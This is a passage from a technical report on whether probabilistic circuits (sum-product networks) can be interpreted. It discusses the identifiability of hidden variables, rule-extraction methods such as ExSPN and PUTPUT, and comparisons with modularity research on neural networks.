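The twin's weights also affect the most probable combination of observed and hidden values. With equal weights, a planned shutdown with no alarm scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and a pressure fault with both alarms scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. If one of the twin's weights is 1, the planned shutdown scores 0.4, which is higher than the pressure fault's score. Max-product on the original circuit implicitly uses twins with a weight of 1, so it favours shallow branches.

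Augmentation can make a circuit quadratically larger, but Peharz and colleagues mainly intend it as a theoretical tool. A program rarely needs to build the augmented circuit.

### Translation into a Bayesian network

*On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks* (Zhao, Melibari and Poupart, 2015) shows how to turn any smooth, decomposable circuit over discrete variables into a Bayesian network with two layers. The top layer has one hidden variable for each sum node, and the bottom layer has the observed variables. Arrows run from each hidden variable to all the observed variables in its sum node's scope. In the plant example, the type of shutdown and the type of fault each have arrows to both alarms.

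The network stores its conditional probabilities in algebraic decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that identical branches can merge. The diagram for the pressure alarm branches first on the type of shutdown. If the shutdown was planned, the alarm's probability is 0. Otherwise the diagram branches on the type of fault, and the probability is 1 for a pressure fault or 0.9 for a cooling fault. A decision diagram is never larger than the circuit, whereas an ordinary table would need a row for every combination of hidden states, which means over a million rows for 20 hidden variables with two states each.

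The translation loses nothing, since a program can recover the circuit by summing out the hidden variables one at a time. Peharz and colleagues showed that the network is a special case of their augmented circuit, the case where each twin has the same weights as the original sum node. The hidden variables are then independent of each other before anyone observes an alarm.

Bayesian networks are usually easier to read than circuits, but when a circuit is converted into one, most of the variables have no names, and there can be thousands of them. An observed variable below ten dense layers of 1,024 sum nodes each has 10,240 hidden parents.

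### Five descriptions of the same applicants

Augmentation defines every hidden variable with mathematical precision, but the variable may not stand for anything in the world. The five circuits in the table all represent the loan distribution, apart from rounding.

| Circuit | Share of applicants in each group | Approved in each group | From district A in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50%, 20%, 30% | 60%, 60%, 90% | 30%, 20%, 20% |
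| First two groups merged | 70%, 30% | 60%, 90% | 27.1%, 20% |
| Last two groups merged | 50%, 50% | 60%, 78% | 30%, 20% |
| Split by decision (X1) | 69%, 31% | 100%, 0% | 24.3%, 26.5% |
| Split by district (X2) | 25%, 75% | 67.2%, 69.6% | 100%, 0% |

The second group can merge with the first because they have the same approval rate, or with the third because they have the same share of applicants from district A. An auditor reading the second circuit might report that the bank favours a group making up 30% of applicants and approves 90% of them. An auditor reading the third might report that the favoured group is half of all applicants, with an approval rate of 78%.

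More records of approvals and districts can't show which description is right, because all five circuits give every possible record the same probability. Two yes-or-no variables have four possible combinations, and their probabilities must add up to one, so three numbers are enough to specify them all. The original circuit uses eight numbers, two for the group sizes and six for the rates within the groups.

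In the last two circuits, the groups have an obvious meaning. París and colleagues say that a sum node represents an observed variable if each of its children carries the indicator for a different value of that variable. The root of each circuit represents the bank's decision or the applicant's district, so it has no hidden variable to interpret.

### When a mixture has only one description

With more observed variables, the ambiguity can disappear. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) study mixtures in which all observed variables are independent within each group. They prove that, with enough variables, the distribution almost always determines the size of each group and the probabilities within it, though the numbering of the groups remains arbitrary. This property, called generic identifiability, allows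 exceptions, but parameters drawn at random from a continuous range have probability zero of being one.

The proof uses a theorem about three-way tables that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. Each of three observed variables has a matrix with one row per group, which lists the probabilities of the variable's values in that group. The variable's Kruskal rank is the largest number k for which every set of k rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If there are r groups and the three ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, the mixture is unique up to renumbering the groups.

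Three yes-or-no variables are therefore usually enough for two groups, because each variable has rank 2 and 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 + 2. To use the theorem with more variables, Allman and colleagues bundle them into three sets and treat each set as one variable. Five yes-or-no variables are enough for three groups, because two bundles of two variables usually have rank 3 each, the remaining variable has rank 2, and 3 + 3 + 2 = 2 × 3 + 2. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and 21 are enough for 1,024.

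Infinitely many sets of parameters can give the same distribution even when a model has fewer parameters than the distribution has free probabilities. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three groups and four yes-or-no variables. The model has 14 parameters and the distribution has 15 free probabilities, but the set of distributions the model can produce has only 13 dimensions, so the distribution doesn't determine a unique set of parameters.

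This suggests adding sensors to the plant. Two alarms can't distinguish a planned shutdown, a pressure fault and a cooling fault without further information. Five sensors usually could, if their responses were independent given the cause. The auditor would also have to know that there were three causes, because Allman and colleagues assume that this number is known. They also assume that the exact distribution of sensor readings is known. With a limited number of records, two causes that produce only slightly different readings may be impossible to tell apart.

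### Why a large circuit may have many descriptions

Some large circuits meet these conditions. Other researchers had already proved that hidden Markov models are generically identifiable, and Allman and colleagues recovered many of the known results with Kruskal's theorem. *Tensorial Mixture Models* (2016) describes certain layered circuits as trees of hidden variables, in which each weight is the probability of a child's state given its parent's state. In such a binary tree, a hidden variable below the root separates three sets of observed variables: those in its left branch, those in its right branch and those outside its scope. Kruskal's theorem can therefore apply to it.

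As in the loan circuit, the root separates only two sets, here the left half and the right half, and its states are generally not unique. An auditor who starts reading at the top, where the divisions look most important, may therefore start with the most arbitrary ones.

Developers also choose the number of hidden states to improve the fit, so it may exceed the number of groups in the data. If two states end up identical, their combined weight can be split between them in any proportion. In the loan circuit, the third group could become two identical groups with weights 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15 and 0.15. Growing a circuit creates near-identical states on purpose.

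Sharing nodes creates another problem. The first two loan groups use the same input node, so they have exactly the same approval rate, which lowers the Kruskal rank of the approval variable to 1. If the rates were random numbers, they would match with probability zero, but circuits share nodes deliberately to save space. A mixture with shared nodes may still be unique, but someone has to check the condition for each such circuit.

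Data can't uniquely determine some hidden variables. Suppose a sum node mixes two distributions over a single binary variable, which has a 60% chance of being 1. The node could be an equal mixture of distributions with a 50% and a 70% chance of 1, or of distributions with a 30% and a 90% chance. Both mixtures give a 60% chance overall, so no data could distinguish them.

Uniqueness results for models with several hidden variables also need restrictions. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) proves uniqueness for certain deep models with discrete hidden layers if their parameters meet stated conditions. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) uses a "subset condition", under which the observed variables that depend on one hidden variable must not be a subset of those that depend on another. Zhao and colleagues' network breaks this condition whenever one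 sum node lies below another, because the lower node's scope is part of the upper node's. The theorem therefore can't be used to show that the circuit has only one description, although it may still have only one.

Training may not find the best description, even if it is unique. Two runs of EM can stop at different imperfect solutions with different hidden states.

### What researchers found inside learned circuits

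Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito (2016), in *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks*, examined circuits learned from five sets of small black-and-white images by a variant of LearnSPN, without using the images' class labels. To see what a node had learned, they used max-product to approximate the most probable setting of the pixels in its scope, then drew the result as a picture.

They drew nine randomly chosen nodes of each size for three of the datasets. Nodes over two or three pixels showed small blobs, medium-sized nodes showed parts of outlines, and the largest showed nearly complete shapes. The learning program had no information about which pixels were adjacent, so it must have found these parts from the pixels' statistical dependence. But at least 80% of the nodes in each circuit they plotted covered three pixels or fewer, and an auditor can learn very little from a picture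 that small.

The researchers then tested whether the nodes were useful for classifying the images. They recorded the log values of all sum and product nodes for each image, then trained a linear classifier on them. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same classifier trained on raw pixels or on the internal values of neural models.

| Images | Classes | Raw pixels | Best circuit | Best neural model |
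|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 2 | 69.3% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Convex and non-convex shapes | 2 | 53.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| Letters | 26 | 75.6% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| Object silhouettes | 101 | 62.7% | 66.6% | 69.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 90.6% | 97.7% | 97.5% |

The nodes contain information about the classes, but this doesn't show that any one node represents a class. The best digit classifier used the values of 16,483 nodes, so it could recognise a seven by combining thousands of them even if none represented sevens. On the rectangles, 537 medium-sized nodes did slightly better than all 796 nodes in the same circuit (98.5% against 97.7%), which suggests that the useful information was mostly about parts of the images.

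A second experiment tested whether images of the same class had similar node values. The researchers labelled a few images and spread each label to images with similar values. With one labelled example per digit, accuracy averaged 61.7% using the sum nodes and 47.4% using raw pixels. On the convex shapes, accuracy with 600 labels was only 54.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The linear classifier had reached 84.7% on those shapes with about 6,700 labels. The circuit's nodes therefore carried information about convexity, but images with similar node values often belonged to different classes.

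Vergari and colleagues did not match individual clusters to classes. An auditor could do this by checking, for example, whether one child of a sum node receives most of the sevens and few other digits. The auditor should use the probability of each hidden state, because a node's value only measures how probable the pixels are under that node's distribution, and an image can have a high value at several children at once.

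They also did not test whether retraining recovers the same nodes, and other evidence on this is indirect. Geh's *Visualizing Generative Sum-Product Networks on Image Reconstruction* coloured the scopes of nodes and showed that two structure-learning algorithms can treat image data very differently. Ju's ten sampled circuits for the NLTCS survey also differed considerably in structure.

To test a particular circuit, an auditor can train it several times and check whether the same pairs of records end up in the same group, a comparison that works even though the states are numbered arbitrarily. Groups that keep changing are poor evidence of real divisions in the data. Recurrence is stronger evidence, but a recurring group may still reflect something uninteresting, such as which scanner produced the images.

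### Giving hidden states a meaning

If the plant's records include the cause of each shutdown, the developer can build a circuit whose root represents that variable. Each child of the root then represents a named cause, and the auditor can check the weights against the records. París and colleagues show that the best-fitting weights of a deterministic circuit are simple proportions, so a weight of 0.3 for pressure faults means that 30% of the training records have that label. If the cause is recorded, two alarms are enough to tell the groups apart.

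A label can still be misleading. If engineers write "pressure fault" whenever they are unsure of the cause, that state will include many unexplained shutdowns. Labelling the root also leaves the sum nodes below it unnamed, and these may divide pressure faults into groups that nobody recognises.

A neural network can supply labels when people haven't provided them. In latent variable distillation, the clusters it finds serve as temporary states for the circuit's hidden variables. An auditor then knows that the network grouped the images in cluster 17 as similar, but has to look at examples to find out what they have in common. If they all show wheels, "wheel" is a reasonable name to try.

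Distillation then removes the labels and continues training, so the states can drift away from their original clusters. The auditor can measure this by computing hidden-state probabilities for images from each cluster. If 95% of the images from cluster 17 still belong mainly to state 17, the name probably still fits. If only 40% do, the auditor needs to look at new examples.

In a hidden Markov model for text, an auditor can also look for meaning in the words that each state produces. If a state's most probable words are "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", the auditor might call it "weekday". *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* points out that a circuit's nodes have an explicit meaning as probabilities, unlike a Transformer's internal values.

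But a state also determines which states are likely to follow. Two states could both produce weekdays, one in the middle of a date and the other at the end of a sentence. The auditor can check the name by predicting what the model will do after a weekday and comparing that with the probabilities each state gives to the next few words.

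## Is a circuit's decomposition the modularity sought in neural networks?

Product nodes look easier to interpret than sum nodes, because an auditor can list the observed variables under each child. But even if one child covers a plant's valves and the other its alarms, the product node's guarantee is too limited to establish that the circuit has a valve part and an alarm part that the auditor can study separately. Researchers hope to find separable parts of this kind in neural networks.

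### What a product node means

When a program samples from a circuit, it chooses values for the variables under each child of a product node without using the values chosen under the other children. The variables under different children are therefore independent of each other given the hidden states chosen above the node.

Take the circuit that LearnSPN built from the plant's shutdown records:

0.4p̄t̄ + 0.6(0.95p + 0.05p̄)(0.95t + 0.05t̄)

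The circuit's second product node makes the two alarms independent within the branch that covers 60% of shutdowns, but they are strongly dependent in the circuit as a whole. The pressure alarm sounds in 57% of all shutdowns and in 95% of those when the temperature alarm sounds.

All dependence between variables comes from the sum nodes. *Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) describes a circuit as a deep mixture of fully factorized distributions, meaning that multiplying out the brackets gives a weighted sum of models that each treat all the variables as independent. An auditor can learn how the valves relate to the alarms from the weights of the sum nodes above the product node that separates them, and from the differences between those sum nodes' branches, but not from the product node itself.

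A product node also gives no information about function. The one in the example doesn't show whether the two alarms have separate wiring or respond to different faults. A large circuit can also have thousands of product nodes over the same sensors, and they may split the sensors in different ways unless the circuit follows a single vtree.

### "Circuit" and "decomposability"

The word "circuit" makes this confusion more likely. In research on neural networks, it usually means a subgraph of a model's components and connections that supports a specific computation (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026), such as the handful of neurons that a language model uses to close a quotation. Researchers have to find such a circuit within the larger network by experiment. A probabilistic circuit is the entire model, and its builder knows every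 node and edge from the start.

"Decomposability" also has two meanings. For Lipton, it means that every part of a model has an intuitive explanation, while for circuits it means that the children of each product node have disjoint scopes. A model can have either property without the other. A RAT-SPN with a million weights is decomposable in the circuit sense, but nobody can explain most of its weights. In a Bayesian network written as a plain product of its tables, each number has a clear meaning, such as the chance of an alarm given a stuck valve, but the tables share variables, so the product is not decomposable in the circuit sense.

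### What researchers look for in neural networks

A modular network would have parts with few connections between them, each doing a job that a person can name and each removable or editable on its own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call a network modular if distinct parts do different things on different inputs. They add that nobody could divide a non-modular network into separate functional units. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding mechanisms that people can study in relative isolation.

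Earlier studies looked for clusters of strongly connected neurons. But *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that a network's mechanisms don't generally line up with single neurons, attention heads or layers. Recent work has therefore tried other ways of finding the parts:

- **Sparse training.** Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.
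- **Parameter decomposition.** Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a finished language model into simple pieces that add up to the original. The model has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Of 9,972 pieces in use, an average of 205 matter at any one position in a text.
- **Attribution graphs.** Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a replacement for part of a language model, made of units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable concept. For a single prompt, they then traced which units contributed to the answer. In an 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next word piece as the original on 50% of test prompts.

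Each method produces candidate parts, but only experiments can show whether those parts behave like modules. An auditor can run the same tests on a probabilistic circuit.

### Removing a part

A circuit does very well when the part is a variable. Summing out the pressure alarm leaves the joint distribution of the other variables unchanged, because the weights of the sum nodes are constants. In the neural circuits that Zuidberg Dos Martires proposes, small neural networks set these weights according to the values of other variables. These circuits are more expressive, but the method for summing out a variable exactly works only if no remaining variable depends on the one being summed out.

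Removing an edge below a sum node also has a predictable effect. Suppose a program deletes the edge and rescales the node's other weights to total one. The new circuit behaves differently only in cases where the old one would have used that edge. If 1% of generated examples use it, no event's probability can change by more than one percentage point. Deleting several edges changes it by at most their combined share, whichever edges they are, as long as every sum node keeps a child. (Conditional probabilities given rare evidence can still change a lot.)

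Neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the pieces of their decomposition so that removing any combination of pieces unimportant for an input would barely change the output. They then searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320 steps, when the predictions bore almost no relation to the originals. They don't think complete robustness is necessary, since such a search can exploit random noise, but they expected to be able to do much better.

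The results were more encouraging when the researchers removed two pieces they had identified as important. After an opening angle bracket and two letters, the same model had given the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the two pieces lowered this to 0.046, and other closing marks became more likely instead.

Gao and colleagues tested larger groups of parts by deleting as many nodes as they could for each of 20 simple coding tasks while the model still performed well. The remaining subgraphs were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The subgraph for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. The model could still do the task when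 the researchers froze all nodes except these 12 at their average values, and deleting only these 12 severely damaged performance.

The researchers could also predict mistakes. One model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Readability requires being able to predict a model's behaviour from its parts, as the researchers did here.

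Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that sparse models had clearly smaller subgraphs on two of three tasks, but that deleting nodes could create a mechanism the full model didn't use. One nonsense task was to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". A subgraph of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller subgraphs but may have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against the deletion method, but they don't settle whether sparse training itself works.

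### Editing a part

In the loan circuit, two of the three groups share the input node 0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1. Lowering the approval rate in that node from 60% to 50% would have the following effects.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, all applicants | 69% | 62% |
| Approval rate, district A | 67.2% | 59.6% |
| Approval rate, elsewhere | 69.6% | 62.8% |
| Share of applicants from district A | 25% | 25% |

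The last row stays the same because its question leaves the edited node's whole scope unspecified. A node returns 1 for any such question, before and after an edit, as long as its probabilities still sum to one. Editing a node therefore never changes the distribution of the variables outside its scope, though it can change how they relate to the variables inside.

The edit is local in its variables, but it affects every group that uses the node. To lower the approval rate in only the first group, the editor would have to copy the node and edit the copy. In the large circuit where most product nodes had 256 parents, a change to one of those nodes would feed into 256 sum nodes.

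Bushnaq and colleagues made a similar edit by hand. They picked a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A small trainable addition to the same weight matrix worked better and had smaller side effects when trained on 947 examples. When trained on only 10, it disturbed unrelated text more than the hand edit did. They chose this behaviour because it seemed to depend on only a few pieces.

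In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed a model's answer by editing an intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the units they had labelled "Texas" and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The labels let them predict what the edit would do. But they report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

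An auditor can calculate every consequence of an edit to a probabilistic circuit, but needs a meaningful label to know which node to edit.

### One role across inputs

A node in a probabilistic circuit always represents the same distribution over the same variables. The input affects only the node's value and how much it contributes to the result. But a person may not be able to describe the node's role, even though its distribution is fixed. For example, a node over eight sensors might contribute mainly when the readings come from a planned shutdown or from one unrelated type of fault.

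Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in neural networks have one describable role. They deleted a weight, found where in a text this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

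A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule held undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't hold undid at most a quarter. The rule could apply to no more than half of the text and had to work reliably on ten new samples.

| Model | Training | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | About 99% of weights forced to zero | 15.0% |
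| Drori's story model | About 98% of weights forced to zero | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | No such constraint | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a general language model | No such constraint | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, but most of the remaining weights still fail. Some may have roles that the rules couldn't express, because the rules looked only at nearby words. A rule also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

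An auditor could ask a similar question about a probabilistic circuit without sample texts. If the proposed rule is "the relief valve is stuck", one pass up the circuit and one pass down give the exact share of an edge's use that falls on such cases. An edge with 95% of its use in such cases would be a good candidate for the name.

### Found in the data or chosen by the designer

LearnSPN learns its splits from the data, but most large circuits use a fixed pattern of splits, which passes every structural check even when it doesn't suit the data. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* compares two vtrees on artificial sequences in which copied items are either adjacent or far apart. The vtree suited to adjacent copies had a loss of 3.16 on those sequences and 6.30 on the others, and the vtree suited to distant copies had almost exactly the reverse. Both circuits are decomposable,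 so decomposability doesn't show that the variables on either side of a split belong in separate groups.

Designers influence the parts of neural networks too. Gao and colleagues chose how many weights could be non-zero, though training determined which ones. The number of units in an attribution graph depends heavily on how many the designer allows. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of active units in the replacements these graphs use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. With their own method, the number of active units stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one above) while the number available increased eightfold, which is evidence that the pieces it finds reflect something in the network.

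A replacement can also compute the right outputs in a different way from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small model whose mechanism is known. The replacement turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single-step computations with the same behaviour. For the same reason, an auditor can't learn how a language model works by inspecting a probabilistic circuit that imitates its outputs.

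### Separate variables, overlapping mechanisms

The best argument for probabilistic circuits is that their separation of variables is easy to check and guaranteed to hold for every input, including untested ones. This separation is most useful at the root. Suppose a circuit models a plant with two production lines, and its root is a product node with one child for each line. An auditor can then answer any question about one line from its own sub-circuit, and an engineer can replace that sub-circuit without changing the model of the other line. These parts are modules by almost any definition. But the model must treat the lines as independent, which would be wrong if they shared a power supply. Lower in the circuit, the separation holds only within particular hidden states.

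The best argument against equating a circuit's decomposition with modularity is that separating variables doesn't separate mechanisms. A language model can use the same quotation-mark detector at every position in a text. In a probabilistic circuit, each position is a different variable, so each needs its own nodes. A hidden Markov model can use the same weights at all positions, but only because its designer tied them.

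Mechanisms that affect the same variables are even harder to separate. Suppose a voltage dip and a heatwave occur independently, and each can disturb the same two alarms. An engineer would describe two mechanisms. A mixture that makes the alarms independent within each state would naturally have four hidden states: neither, dip only, heatwave only and both. The dip's effect appears in two of these, so an engineer who installs better voltage protection has to update both states consistently. With 20 such disturbances acting on the same set of alarms, the circuit may need more than a million states, and the dip would appear in half of them.

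## Can a learned circuit be turned into something a person can read?

Nobody can read a circuit with a million unnamed states node by node, so researchers have tried to translate learned circuits into shorter descriptions and to build circuits whose parts have names from the start.

### Grouping the hidden variables

One option is to turn the circuit back into a Bayesian network. The conversion by Zhao and colleagues gives every sum node its own hidden variable, so the network can have thousands of them. *Sum-Product Network Decompilation* (Butz, Oliveira and Peharz, 2019) presents SPN2BN, a program that reduces this number by treating all sum nodes with the same scope and depth as one variable. For example, it turns a dense layer of 1,024 sum nodes over the same sensors into a single variable.

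One example starts with a hidden Markov model with three hidden variables. Compiling it and summing out the hidden variables gives a circuit with five sum nodes, from which SPN2BN recovers three hidden variables and the original arrows. Any independence a reader finds in the resulting network also holds in the circuit's distribution.

However, the grouping assumes that the circuit was compiled from a Bayesian network by a particular method, which isn't true of a learned circuit. The variables also remain unnamed, and Butz and colleagues point out that no method can recover the original labels because the circuit no longer contains them.

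### Replacing hidden groups with observed conditions

In *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Athresh Karanam and colleagues avoid hidden variables. Their program, ExSPN, describes a circuit through context-specific independences, which hold only under certain conditions. In one of their examples, studying and passing an exam are independent among students who didn't sit it, but linked among those who did.

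ExSPN produces a tree of such statements in five steps:

1. It rewrites the circuit in a standard form, with single-variable distributions at the bottom. This can square the circuit's size.
2. It assigns each training record to one child of every sum node that the record reaches. If the learning program didn't store these assignments, ExSPN uses max-product to choose the child.
3. It deletes the sum nodes and connects their parents directly to their children. Each node of the resulting tree lists its variables and shows which of them the circuit treats as independent.
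4. It trains a small decision tree to predict from the observed variables which records went to each branch. The most important conditions become the branch's label.
5. It can then remove branches that contain few records.

This works well on the circuit that LearnSPN built from the plant's shutdown records. It gives the rule "if at least one alarm sounded, the two alarms are independent", which is almost exactly true of the data and involves no hidden groups.

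Karanam and colleagues tested ExSPN on 11 datasets, with circuits of 7 to 342 product nodes. They derived one rule from each product node and kept only the rules that covered enough records and whose labels had a precision and recall of at least 0.7. Precision is the share of records matching the label that belong to the branch, and recall is the share of the branch's records that match the label.

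| Data | Variables | All rules | Rules kept | Average conditions per kept rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC | 17 | 8 | 8 | 4.1 |
| Pregnancy study | 8 | 104 | 31 | 6.6 |
| Abalone | 9 | 194 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Adult | 15 | 263 | 19 | 7.4 |
| Plants | 70 | 342 | 23 | 6.2 |

A person can read 23 rules in a few minutes, although a rule with six or seven conditions takes some effort. Apriori, a standard program that finds if-then rules directly in data, produced 1,043 rules for Plants, but these averaged fewer than two conditions each. The number of rules is a poor guide to how well they describe the circuit. Karanam and colleagues did not measure how closely the kept rules match the circuit's probabilities, and on Abalone they discarded 98% of the rules.

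### Which rules were wrong

To check the rules, the researchers generated data from three small Bayesian networks with known independences. They trained a circuit on each dataset, extracted rules with ExSPN, and counted a rule as correct if it held for at least 80% of the records it covered. On the Asia network, a standard example about lung disease, 22 of 25 extracted independences were correct. On the Earthquake and Cancer networks, 10 of 12 were.

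In five of the seven errors, the extracted rules treated two causes as independent even when their shared effect had been observed. In the Earthquake network, for example, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The two causes are independent in general, but once the alarm has sounded, ruling out a burglary makes an earthquake much more likely. The extracted rules omitted this dependence. The Cancer rules had the same error for pollution and smoking, and the Asia rules had it for lung cancer and tuberculosis. An auditor investigating an accident often needs to know how ruling out one cause affects the probability of another.

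The test doesn't show whether the circuit had learned the wrong independences or ExSPN had misdescribed it. The loan circuit shows how a misdescription can happen. Max-product assigns every approved applicant from outside district A to the third group, because that group's contribution of 0.216 is slightly larger than the first group's 0.210. It assigns everyone else to the first group. The second group has a weight of 20%, but no one is assigned to it, so the description leaves it out.

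ExSPN would then label the third group "approved and from outside district A". For the first group, it would report that approval and district are independent among all other applicants. But 67% of those other applicants from district A are approved, and none from elsewhere are. The circuit's product node makes approval and district independent within a hidden group to which each applicant belongs only with some probability. This independence no longer holds when the program assigns each applicant to one group and describes that group by observed facts.

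Some groups also seem to be lost in practice. When Karanam and colleagues assigned the Abalone records after training, ExSPN produced only 157 rules from 194 product nodes.

The real-world test used records from a study of first pregnancies. At the top of the tree, body mass index is independent of the other variables in women without gestational diabetes, but depends on age, race and education in women who have it. David Haas, a co-author and subject expert, confirmed these independences. That is encouraging, but he was one expert checking his own team's results, and he judged only whether the statements were plausible, not whether he could use them to predict the circuit's answers.

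The finished tree contains none of the circuit's weights, so it can't give any probabilities. Karanam and colleagues prove that a program can recover the structure of a tree-shaped circuit from the full tree, but this doesn't work once branches have been removed. The auditor should therefore keep the circuit and use it to check the rules. If a rule's label fixes the values of some variables, a few evaluations of the circuit give the exact probabilities needed to test whether two other variables are independent given those values. This check would expose the false rule in the loan example.

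### Describing only the likely cases

In *Deriving Comprehensible Theories from Probabilistic Circuits*, Bocklandt, Meert and colleagues (2024) summarise a circuit as a logical formula. They worked with a music-streaming company whose playlists are database queries. The company's music experts have to check each query, because a single unsuitable song could spoil the atmosphere at a funeral home. The researchers' program, PUTPUT, trains a circuit on example songs and turns it into a query that finds similar ones.

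PUTPUT uses the same translation into logic as de Colnet and Mengel, so its formula starts out true wherever the circuit's probability is positive. But a learned circuit usually gives every state a positive probability, so the formula would be true of every song. PUTPUT therefore sets a probability threshold and searches for a formula that is true of the records above it. It first prunes the edges that carry little flow, then removes input nodes one at a time as long as the match doesn't get worse. It measures the match by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match.

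In the plant circuit, both alarms sound in 54% of shutdowns and neither in 40%. With a threshold of 10%, the formula would be "either both alarms sound or neither does". A person can grasp this at once, but it leaves out the roughly 6% of shutdowns in which only one alarm sounds.

### A measure of incomprehensibility

Bocklandt and colleagues also propose a way to score how hard a formula is to read. They write the formula as a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause offers one or more alternatives. If a variable has m possible values and a clause allows v of them, the variable adds

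−(v/m) log₂(v/m)

to the clause's score. With eight musical styles, "only metal" scores 0.375, "anything except metal" scores 0.17, and a choice of four styles scores 0.5. The idea is that people find it easier to remember a rule that allows very few values or nearly all of them.

Clauses that share a variable are harder to read because the reader has to consider them together. The measure therefore takes each clause's score, adds the scores of all clauses that share a variable with it, and sums the results over the whole formula. Ten clauses that score 0.5 each give a total of 5 if they share no variables and 50 if every pair shares one.

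Bocklandt and colleagues tested PUTPUT on 2,500 black-and-white images of digits, training each circuit on 25 images of one digit. The table shows the averages.

| Stage | Circuit size | Incomprehensibility | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 4,542 | – | – |
| After pruning edges | 2,595 | 2,650 | 0.764 |
| After removing input nodes | 391 | 55 | 0.771 |

The second step made the formulas about 48 times easier to read by this measure without lowering the F1 score. The final precision was 0.74, so the circuit did not give a high probability to about a quarter of the images that a typical formula accepted.

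One formula for zeros uses only seven of the 784 pixels. It requires one particular pixel to be white, two others to be black, and at least one of another two to be white. It places a similar either-or condition on the last two. It scores only 3.5 on the measure above, so it is much easier to read than the average formula.

The formula also accepts a picture of a four. It accepts 9/128, or about 7%, of all possible black-and-white images, nearly all of which are random noise. It separates most zeros from other digits in the database, but it doesn't describe what a zero looks like. Someone who used it to predict how the circuit would treat an unfamiliar image could be badly wrong.

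The measure also doesn't depend on whether the variables mean anything to the reader, so "Pixel 22 in row 12 is white" gets the same score as "the patient smokes". Bocklandt and colleagues did not test whether people find formulas with lower scores easier to understand.

### The playlist comparison

The playlist tests used 360,000 songs described by features that mean something to a music expert, such as year, style and mood. Each test gave PUTPUT a tenth of the songs in a hidden playlist and compared its query with the whole playlist. Some playlists followed one concept, such as rock. Others combined two concepts with "or", or contained songs that met exactly one of two conditions. The tests compared PUTPUT with an earlier method, published by Goyal and colleagues in 2022, that learns decision trees and converts them into queries. The table uses whichever of the earlier method's four versions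 had the highest F1 score.

| Playlist | Method | F1 | Precision | Incomprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | PUTPUT | 0.726 | 0.894 | 71 |
| One concept | Decision trees | 0.704 | 0.606 | 83 |
| Either of two concepts | PUTPUT | 0.732 | 0.816 | 380 |
| Either of two concepts | Decision trees | 0.767 | 0.994 | 135 |
| Exactly one of two conditions | PUTPUT | 0.656 | 0.750 | 99 |
| Exactly one of two conditions | Decision trees | 0.595 | 0.467 | 82 |

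PUTPUT did worse in both accuracy and readability on playlists that combined two concepts with "or". Bocklandt and colleagues attribute the difference in readability to how their measure treats the decision-tree method, which produces about nine queries for such a playlist instead of one. Another likely reason is that PUTPUT writes a query as a list of clauses. If each concept has five conditions, expressing "all of these or all of those" this way takes 25 clauses, many of which share variables.

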